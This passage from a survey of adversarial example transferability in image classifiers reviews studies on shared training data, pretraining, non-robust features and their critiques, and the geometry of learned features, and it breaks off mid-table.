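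The percentage of shared examples also refers only to the classes that both networks learned. If two networks each learned 50 classes and have 5 in common, only about a tenth of their training images are the same even at "100% shared". Averaging over such cases makes any effect of sharing examples look smaller.

The budget is a bigger worry because Richards and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the common 8/255. A change that large can ruin a small photograph without exploiting any particular weakness, and they didn't compare the attacks with random noise. Even so, the success rate was only 35% in one of the better cases on Mini-ImageNet, with half the classes and three-quarters of the examples shared. These figures are also hard to compare with other studies because the training sets were halved, and networks trained on less data are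 usually less accurate even before an attack.

Richards and colleagues suspected that part of the irregularity came from the attack. If a surrogate was trained on two similar dog breeds, an attack can succeed by changing its prediction from one breed to the other, but this is useless against a target that wasn't trained on the second breed. They hid a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step and averaged the perturbations over 100 selections. With this masked attack, the number of shared classes had little effect on success, which rose steadily with the proportion of shared examples on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. A preliminary run on part of ImageNet showed the same general pattern. They present no masked results for CIFAR-10, so the negative correlation there remains unexplained.

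*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) compared the target's actual training images with fresh ones, using a more ordinary budget of 8/255. In federated learning, many users train one model together, each on their own images, and a server averages the updates. The study divided CIFAR-10 among 100 users, 500 images each, and supposed that some of them would later turn hostile and train a surrogate on the images they had trained on.

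A surrogate trained on the target's training images worked better than one trained on other images from the same distribution. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective, but CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in its classes as well as its images, so the failure can't be attributed to the images alone.

The same experiments show how easily other factors can hide the effect of the data. A ResNet-50 surrogate trained on the images of 20 users reached a transfer rate of 90%, while one trained on all 50,000 images reached only 72%, even though it shared five times as many examples with the target. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training method. They trained the surrogate in the ordinary way, on one machine, whereas the target was trained jointly, and they concluded that this mismatch became the main obstacle once the surrogate had enough data to be accurate. When they trained the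 surrogate by averaging updates too, the transfer rate kept rising with the number of users and reached 99%. Dividing the surrogate's images among simulated users in the same way as the target's made no significant difference.

At the other extreme, when the surrogate was trained on the images of only one or two users, the transfer rate was about 3%, even though the target had trained on all of them. A surrogate has to learn the task reasonably well before its weaknesses resemble the target's, so having only a few of the target's training examples is of little use to an attacker.

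### No shared examples and no shared classes

In all of these experiments except the one with CIFAR-100, the training data for surrogate and target came from the same distribution. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) used surrogates and targets that shared neither images nor classes. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "big cat" and "beetle", and divided these in two ways, each time giving 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. In the easier division, both sides had some dogs, cats and vehicles, though of different kinds. In the harder one, the surrogates got all the dogs, and the targets got all the cats and road vehicles.

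An attacker can't directly optimize a picture towards the class "spider" using a surrogate that wasn't trained on that class. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore first ran ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes through the target to see how it classified them. The target often classified beetles as spiders, for instance, so an attacker who wants it to output "spider" can push a picture towards the surrogate's class "beetle". The correspondence between classes depended mostly on the data and hardly at all on the target's architecture.

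They tried two attacks at a budget of 16/255, one using the surrogates' final output and the other using their intermediate layers. They counted only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

| | Easier division | Harder division |
|---|---|---|
| Output attack: any wrong answer | 25–32% | 24–30% |
| Output attack: the chosen wrong answer | 1–14% | 2–9% |
| Intermediate-layer attack: any wrong answer | 43–76% | 44–61% |
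| Intermediate-layer attack: the chosen wrong answer | 2–69% | 6–45% |

The ranges cover the different pairs of classes, each averaged over six target networks. The untargeted rates for the output attack are almost the same in both divisions, which would make sense if much of that success came from degrading the picture. Inkawhich and colleagues didn't test random noise, so we don't know how much this contributed. The targeted rates are better evidence, because a network with 15 classes would rarely output the attacker's chosen class by accident, yet for the best pairs it did so in well over half of all cases. The targeted rates for the best pairs were also lower in the harder division, where the two sets of classes had less in common.

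Both sides still consisted of ImageNet photographs, collected and labelled in the same way. To change that as well, Inkawhich and colleagues used ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, a separate collection of scene photographs. The intermediate-layer attack caused errors on 76% to 95% of images and produced the chosen answer on 7% to 81%. The highest targeted rate, 81%, was for "shoe shop", one of the few classes that the two collections share. "Campsite" still reached 60%, although the surrogates' closest class was "mountain tent".

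Photographs of different things have a lot in common, such as edges, textures and lighting, but other kinds of data may not. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports strong transfer between models trained on the same set of recordings from body-worn sensors, but poor transfer between models trained on different sets. It attributes the difference to how much the sets' distributions overlap. On that account, transfer depends on how many of the same useful patterns a network can find in both datasets.

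### Subtracting everything except the data

A different approach is to keep the dataset fixed, vary everything else, and see which part of a perturbation still works. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, assumed that a perturbation $\Delta x$ is the sum of three parts, due to the random start ("noise"), the architecture and the data:

$$\Delta x = \Delta x_{\text{noise}} + \Delta x_{\text{arch}} + \Delta x_{\text{data}}.$$

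To find the noise part, they trained ten copies of one network from different random starts. They built $\Delta x$ by attacking the first copy, and a second perturbation, $\Delta x_{\text{nr}}$ (for "noise-reduced"), by attacking the average output of the other nine. A weakness that only one copy has should mostly disappear in this average. They then removed from $\Delta x$ whatever pointed along $\Delta x_{\text{nr}}$:

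$$\Delta x_{\text{noise}} \approx \Delta x - P_{\Delta x_{\text{nr}}}(\Delta x), \qquad P_u(v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot u}\,u.$$

Here $P_u(v)$ is the projection of $v$ onto $u$, the part of $v$ that lies along $u$. The remainder is perpendicular to $\Delta x_{\text{nr}}$.

They separated architecture from data in the same way, this time averaging over perturbations built on several architectures to get $\Delta x_{\text{data}}$:

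$$\Delta x_{\text{arch}} \approx \Delta x_{\text{nr}} - P_{\Delta x_{\text{data}}}(\Delta x_{\text{nr}}).$$

He and colleagues tested the parts on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet18, they measured how often each part changed the attacked network's answer and the answers of five fresh copies that had not been used to build it.

| Perturbation | Original network | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perturbation | 68.3% | 46.7% |
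| Noise-reduced part | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Noise part | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The noise part was nearly as effective as the whole perturbation on the original network, but its success rate fell by two-thirds on fresh copies. The noise-reduced part worked about equally well on both, although He and colleagues had built it without attacking the original network. Results were similar for DenseNet121, another convolutional network, where the noise part's success rate fell from 64.9% to 29.6%.

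The lengths of the two parts give a better idea of their proportions than these percentages, which aren't shares of the weakness (the rates for the two parts add up to far more than the rate for the whole). He and colleagues wrote the original perturbation as 1.319 units along the noise direction plus 0.386 units along the noise-reduced one. Since the two directions are perpendicular, the noise part accounts for about 92% of the squared length, and the whole perturbation lies about 74 degrees from the noise-reduced direction. An attack on a single network therefore consists mostly of changes peculiar to that network, and the small remainder produces much of its effect on other networks.

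The separation is rough, though. With three networks instead of ten, the noise part fooled 29.2% of fresh copies, and with five it fooled 24.6%, so even with ten it probably contains some shared weakness. Doubling the budget raised its success on fresh copies from 20.3% to 40.0%. He and colleagues also trained every network for only ten passes through the data to save computing time, and networks trained to completion might agree either more or less than these did.

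In the second step they compared four convolutional architectures. The architecture part of a ResNet18 perturbation changed the answers of fresh ResNet18 copies 36.9% of the time and those of other architectures 30.3% of the time. The gap was wider for GoogLeNet, at 44.8% and 26.2%. The data part worked about as well on other architectures as on the surrogate's own (60.8% and 54.8% for ResNet18).

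The experiment doesn't justify the name "data part", because He and colleagues used only one dataset, CIFAR-10. They isolated whatever the four architectures share, but the architectures may share it for reasons other than the data. All four process images through layers of small sliding filters, and all four were trained by similar methods. To show that this part depends on the data, one would have to train the same architectures on a different half of CIFAR-10, or on another dataset, and check whether the part stops working.

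### Architecture, pretraining and training data side by side

Mamede and colleagues varied both architecture and training data, so the effects of the two can be compared under the same attack. They trained 60 detectors, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Four of the training sets each covered one type of manipulation (swapped faces, transferred expressions, fully synthetic faces or edited features), and the fifth covered all four. Each detector served as a surrogate for attacking every other detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack.

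Mamede and colleagues sorted the pairs into groups in which only the factor of interest varied. To measure the effect of training data, they fixed the architecture and pretraining of the surrogate and of the target, compared pairs that shared a training set with pairs that didn't, and averaged the differences over all groups. A simple average over pairs with the same training data would have mixed in differences in architecture and pretraining. They used two attacks with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack runs several standard attacks in turn, and CW–EOT looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise.

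| What surrogate and target share | Added success, AutoAttack (95% interval) | Added success, CW–EOT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 points (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 points (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 points (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 points (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 points (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 points (4.4 to 9.9) |

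The effect of shared training data was six times as large under CW–EOT as under AutoAttack, so how much of the overlap the data explain depends on the attack, even for a fixed set of models. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same architecture may respond alike to very small changes to an image, that networks trained on the same data learn some of the same misleading cues, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They didn't measure gradients or internal features, so this is a conjecture.

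The study probably underestimates the effect of shared training data in one respect. All 60 detectors were trained on the same real faces, so even pairs with "different" training data had many images in common. On the other hand, changing the type of manipulation changes the distribution as well as the examples. The study has no pairs trained on different images of the same type, so it can't separate those two effects. Sharing examples also didn't always make attacks transfer well. The training set with all four manipulations included every edited face used to train the edited-face detectors, yet under CW–EOT only 13% to 14% of attacks transferred between those two groups. Between detectors trained on the combined set and those trained on the other three types, 24% to 34% transferred.

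Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so their intervals reflect variation between detectors but not how much retraining would change any one of them.

### Pretraining as a shared source of weakness

The large effect of pretraining in that study could have two causes. Detectors with the same architecture and pretraining start from identical weights, and some of those weights may remain after the later training. Detectors with different architectures can't share weights, but they can still learn the same things from the same pretraining images. This second cause must account for much of the effect, because the design implies that 750 of the 870 groups in the pretraining comparison paired different architectures. However, the two kinds of pretraining used different images for different tasks, and Mamede and colleagues chose the later training settings separately for each, so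 the comparison combines the effects of several differences.

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on a new task) inherited adversarial weaknesses from the pretrained model. They traced these weaknesses to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Two companies could therefore train on separate private datasets and still share some weaknesses if both started from a model pretrained on ImageNet.

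When the two models start from the same public weights, the attacker may need very little else. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested this with more than 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets. A backbone is the pretrained part of a network, which turns an image into features that the later layers classify. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the experiment used 352 models from 21 families of public backbones, fine-tuned on four datasets with four techniques. The surrogates varied in what else they shared with the target, such as the fine-tuning data or technique.

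The simplest attack used only the public backbone, without knowing the target's task, data or final layers. It did much better than attacks that repeatedly queried the target, and came close to a white-box attack. Knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing all the other details of how the target had been trained. Models that share a backbone don't count as independently trained, even if their owners have never exchanged data.

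## First proposed cause: predictive patterns that small changes can flip

Adversarial examples transfer even between networks that have no training images in common, so shared images can't be the whole cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the shared weakness to non-robust features of the data distribution, which are faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with any others that help it predict, and a perturbation that reverses one can fool every network that relies on it.

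On this account, a fooled network is applying a pattern it correctly learned from the data. Earlier explanations, such as overfitting or the large number of input dimensions, mostly treated adversarial examples as faults in the model.

### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

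$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation an attacker can add:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

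The difference is easy to calculate for linear features, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out. Let $f(x) = a \cdot x / \sigma$, where $a$ is a direction of length 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

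Suppose two patterns each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the budget is 0.25. If the first pattern has a standard deviation of 1, its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.25/1 = 0.35. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, its robust usefulness is 0.6 − 0.25/0.1 = −1.9. On ordinary images the second pattern is as informative as the first, but it varies so little that an attacker can easily make it point to the wrong class.

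Goh looked for such patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. Individually, the fragile directions were poor predictors, but adding many of them together, each with the right sign, produced a feature that was both useful and fragile.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. The first pattern above can be combined, in equal parts, with an unrelated pattern that is as fragile as the second but doesn't predict anything. The mixture has a correlation of 0.42 with the label and a robust usefulness of about −1.35, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything predictive in it comes from a robust pattern. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that takes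 the same values on all natural images. The case for the account therefore depends more on experiments than on the definition.

### Why two models would learn the same ones

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones, because any useful feature lowers the loss. A fragile feature that belongs to the data distribution is useful to every model trained on a sample from it, even when the samples don't overlap. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that separately trained models are likely to learn similar fragile features, and that an attack on such a feature in one model will work on the others. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

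A simple model from the same paper makes the reasoning concrete. Suppose the two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the inputs vary. The best classifier is

$$\text{predicted } y = \mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big).$$

If the coordinates vary independently, each one's weight is its entry in $\mu$ divided by its variance. A coordinate that differs only slightly between the classes gets a large weight if it varies even less within them, so a small change to it can flip the answer. Two learners with large, separate samples will estimate nearly the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so they will be vulnerable to small changes in nearly the same directions.

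Neural networks trained on the same data are not guaranteed to learn the same features. A set of photographs may contain far more useful features than a network needs, so two networks could rely on different ones. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that not every model will necessarily learn a feature present in the data, and that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. This explanation therefore needs evidence that real datasets contain predictive features that small changes can flip, and that adversarial examples made for one network fool others that share those features.

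### Training on images that look mislabelled

To show that the features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the only clues to the correct class were adversarial perturbations:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$. In one version $t$ is random. In the other it is fixed by the original class, as $t = y + 1$, with the last class going to the first.
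3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network assigns it to $t$.
4. Label the perturbed image $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, each image could be changed by at most 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by less than 1% of its range. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".

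| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks also scored well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class.

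The version with random targets supports this conclusion less firmly. An image's visible content has no connection with its new label at first, but the attack can create one. If it makes every image labelled "frog" slightly greener, a new network can learn that green means frog and then recognize real frog pictures by their much stronger green. Green is a robust feature, so this success wouldn't come from fragile ones.

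*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect using ten linear features taken from a robust linear model. A classifier restricted to those features and trained on the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set. This was 13.5 points above chance, about a quarter of the full network's 53.3-point margin. The true share may be larger because a linear model can find only some robust features.

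With fixed targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. In this version, every picture of class $y$ is labelled $y + 1$, so a network that relies on visible content will learn to answer $y + 1$ and fail on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues said they designed this version partly to rule out leakage.

The fixed-target network gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues built the training images with an adversarially trained network instead, a network trained on them gave the correct label for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Correct labels were common only when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, as expected if ordinary networks use fragile features that robust ones avoid.

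The same result answers Goh's point about mixtures. If each fragile feature were a robust pattern mixed with useless noise, the attack would flip only the noise. The new network would then learn to associate the robust pattern with the wrong label and fail on clean images.

The experiment has been replicated, though the numbers vary. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, had each replicated it independently. With fixed targets on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran obtained 33.2% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ budget and 23.7% under an $\ell_\infty$ one. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) obtained 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 33.4% in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. All four results are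 well above chance but only half to three-quarters of the original 43.7%, so that figure is not a fixed measure of how much fragile features contribute.

### Five architectures as a test of transfer

The relabelling experiment shows that a second network can learn these features when the training set has no better ones. It doesn't show that two normally trained networks learn the same features, or that shared features are why adversarial examples transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues tested that link separately.

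They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images built with one ResNet-50. They also trained each architecture normally and recorded how often adversarial examples from that ResNet-50 fooled it. The examples more often fooled architectures that learned more from the fixed-target images, as measured by clean test accuracy. The pattern held for targeted transfer too.

Five points are weak evidence for a general rule. If the two rankings were unrelated, all five architectures would still fall in the same order once in 120 tries, so even a perfect match would be suggestive at most. With five points, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.99. The points also share one source network, so an unusual ResNet-50 would affect them all.

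Similarity between architectures could also explain this result. An architecture that processes images much as ResNet-50 does might both learn easily from ResNet-50's perturbations and have decision boundaries in similar places, without fragile features causing the transfer. Separating the two explanations would require changing which features a network learns while keeping its architecture fixed.

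### Examples that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran's experiment varied the perturbations instead. He attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 while using ten other ResNet18s, trained from different random starts, to steer the attack away from shared weaknesses. Each step lowered the attacked network's loss on the target class $t$ and the other networks' average loss on the correct class $y$:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(f_i(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

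He then tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. The middle columns below count only cases where the network gave the chosen wrong label.

| Attack and budget | Success on attacked network | Success on fresh network | Clean accuracy of a network trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
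| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new attack fooled the network it targeted almost every time but almost never fooled the fresh network. Networks trained on these examples learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, and they gave the shifted label for 75.9% of clean images in the $\ell_\infty$ case and 70.8% in the $\ell_2$ case. Some adversarial examples therefore don't use features that other networks can learn, and Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs".

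Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took the result as support for the link between useful features and transfer, because models also learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

Nakkiran's experiment adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because the attack kept ten networks confident in the original class and so removed most of what another network of the same kind could have used. An eleventh network was unlikely to learn the target class from what was left. Still, the experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed the content of the perturbation, which the comparison of five architectures could not do, and transfer and learning disappeared together.

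Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear rule can separate the two even if every pixel moves by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorizing the wrong labels.

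Nakkiran didn't report whether this weakness transfers. If it does, two networks would have to memorize the same wrong labels, so sharing the actual training examples could matter in a way that Ilyas and colleagues' account doesn't cover.

### Is the second network just copying the first?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled all the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set.

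In another of his examples, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned a digit to every picture in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might get the label 8. A second network, trained only on those pictures of clothes and their assigned digits, reached 91% accuracy on real handwritten digits.

Wallace explains the relabelling experiment as distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first from its outputs. Even a wrong output carries information about how the first network decides. If this explanation is right, the experiment may reveal more about the first network than about the perturbations.

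Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network must be copying features rather than weights, since the experiment works across architectures. They argued that the copied features would give good accuracy on natural images only if they were useful there. They also pointed to Nakkiran's dataset, in which every label matches the first network's answer, yet the second network doesn't learn to classify clean images correctly.

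That is a good defence of the claim that the features are useful. But Wallace's objection still matters for transfer, because a network trained on another network's outputs is not independently trained. Transfer between independently trained networks would require each to learn the same feature from correctly labelled images alone, which is harder than learning it from another network's outputs.

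### Networks that learn without labels

If fragile features are a general property of the data, networks trained in other ways on the same images might learn them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

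They separated the features with a method that Ilyas and colleagues had also used, separate from the relabelling experiment. The method starts with an unrelated image and changes it until the last internal layer of a trained network responds to it almost as it does to $x$, then gives the changed image the same label as $x$. Using an adversarially trained network produces a "robust" dataset, and using an ordinary network produces a "non-robust" one.

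Li and colleagues trained networks on each dataset in all four ways, including ordinary supervised learning. To measure what each network had learned, they added a linear classifier and tested it on natural images. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy of a network trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.074 with contrastive learning.

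The gap also appeared in the other direction. Using non-robust features taken from a contrastive network, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

Attacks hardly transferred between the kinds of training either. With a budget of 4/255, perturbations that raised the contrastive loss cut classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. This attack was weak partly because of the details of the contrastive loss, since a simpler attack that pushed the network's internal response away from its original value cut accuracy to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly cut accuracy to 0.8%.

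A second test removed this difference by using the classification loss for every attack. Examples still transferred well among three supervised architectures and poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

This result narrows the account more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it correlates with a label, and a network trained to fill in hidden patches has no particular reason to learn a faint pattern that predicts "frog". But the result does rule out the stronger claim that the data alone determine what every network learns. The supervised and contrastive networks learned from the same CIFAR-10 images, yet attacks hardly transferred between them. Transfer seems to require similar training objectives as well as similar data.

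### Fragile parts of visible things

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, whereas the account so far has treated robust and non-robust features as separate. They call this entanglement. If they are right, a perturbation can look like meaningless noise even though it changes a feature of the animal.

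To test the idea, they trained networks on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, where mainly non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's internal responses, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

| Training images | Accuracy on robust-feature CIFAR-10 images (chance 10%) | Accuracy on robust-feature ImageNet-9 images (chance 11.1%) |
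|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover test images built from networks with four levels of robustness. ImageNet-9 uses the same nine groups as Restricted ImageNet at a lower resolution. The random-target rates could include leakage of the kind Goh measured. The fixed-target rates are better evidence because visible content should push them below chance. On CIFAR-10, however, they are only slightly above chance.

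The test depends on the rebuilt images containing only robust features, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on a "robust" CIFAR-10 set gave 48.3% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.25, compared with 4.5% after training on the original images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255, a network trained on the robust set had only 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to build the set. Li and colleagues also found little robustness under a strong attack, and almost none when they used self-supervised learning.

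Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the data aren't the only source of weakness. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the new network at that budget also affected other networks trained the same way. They concluded that robust features are partly built from fragile ones, which ordinary training had recovered from the supposedly robust images. The result fits entanglement, but it could also arise if rebuilding the images leaves some unrelated fragile patterns behind.

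Entanglement would help explain why separate networks learn the same fragile features. Whiskers appear in nearly every collection of cat pictures, whereas an artefact of one camera or labelling process may not. So models that have only a task in common could still share some weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) indirectly supports this. It found that adversarially trained networks relied more on recognizable parts of objects, and that attacks built using those networks transferred better.

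### How many adversarial examples use shared features

Some adversarial examples use features that other networks share, and some don't. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by comparing the average output of four retrained networks on an image before and after an attack on a fifth. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and divided it by the typical distance between clean images of the original and target classes. A score of 1 means the attack changed the other networks' output as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would, and a score near 0 means the attack barely changed it.

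They ran a 100-step targeted PGD attack on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and counted only the successful examples.

| Budget | Share of successful examples with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Most successful examples at the smallest budget exploited something specific to the attacked network, but almost none did at 8/255. This may help explain why larger budgets raise transfer rates even when the attack already succeeds on the surrogate. With a larger budget, PGD can exploit the features that other networks also use.

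The score can't prove that shared features cause transfer, because it is based on the assumption that whatever affects other networks is a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between ordinary PGD examples and examples built with Nakkiran's method. They applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to both. The PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Those built with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original class 85.7% of the time.

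Training can also affect one kind without the other. Sharpness-aware minimization, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, cut the share of examples with scores below 0.10 at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to change the features shared with other networks stayed at 0.38 in the $\ell_2$ norm, compared with 1.61 for adversarially trained networks.

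*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a recent paper by Wang and colleagues, fits this account less well. It compared which image regions make different classifiers vulnerable to attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive only between adversarially trained ones. PGD examples also transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers. If ordinary networks rely on many of the same fragile features, their vulnerable regions should overlap at least somewhat.

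The choice of networks may partly explain the disagreement. Crawford and colleagues compared retrained copies of one architecture, while Wang and colleagues compared different architectures. Fragile features may therefore be widely shared among retrained copies of one architecture but much less so across architectures.

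## Second proposed cause: the geometry of the data and of learned features

Two networks may also share weaknesses because of how the classes are laid out in input space, or because of how the networks internally arrange the features they have learned. The first kind of explanation allows exact proofs for simple models and lets researchers calculate how much of the shared weakness comes from shared training examples and how much from a shared distribution. The second kind is newer, and nearly all of the direct evidence for it comes from artificial tasks.

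### Networks that resemble one linear classifier

The oldest explanation of transfer, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), starts from the same claim as FGSM, that common networks behave almost linearly. If so, any long enough perturbation that points even partly along the gradient should change the answer. Adversarial examples should therefore fill broad regions, and a second model whose gradient points roughly the same way should misclassify many of the same inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction, the network's scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes.

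"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that two models' gradients would agree because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training set. Because learning algorithms generalize, that classifier would have about the same weights when trained on different subsets of the data, so the adversarial directions would be about the same too.

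They tested this on MNIST with adversarial examples built on a deep maxout network, which is made of linear pieces. They tried the examples on softmax regression, which is linear, and on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near certain learned points.

| Agreement with the maxout network's wrong answer | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
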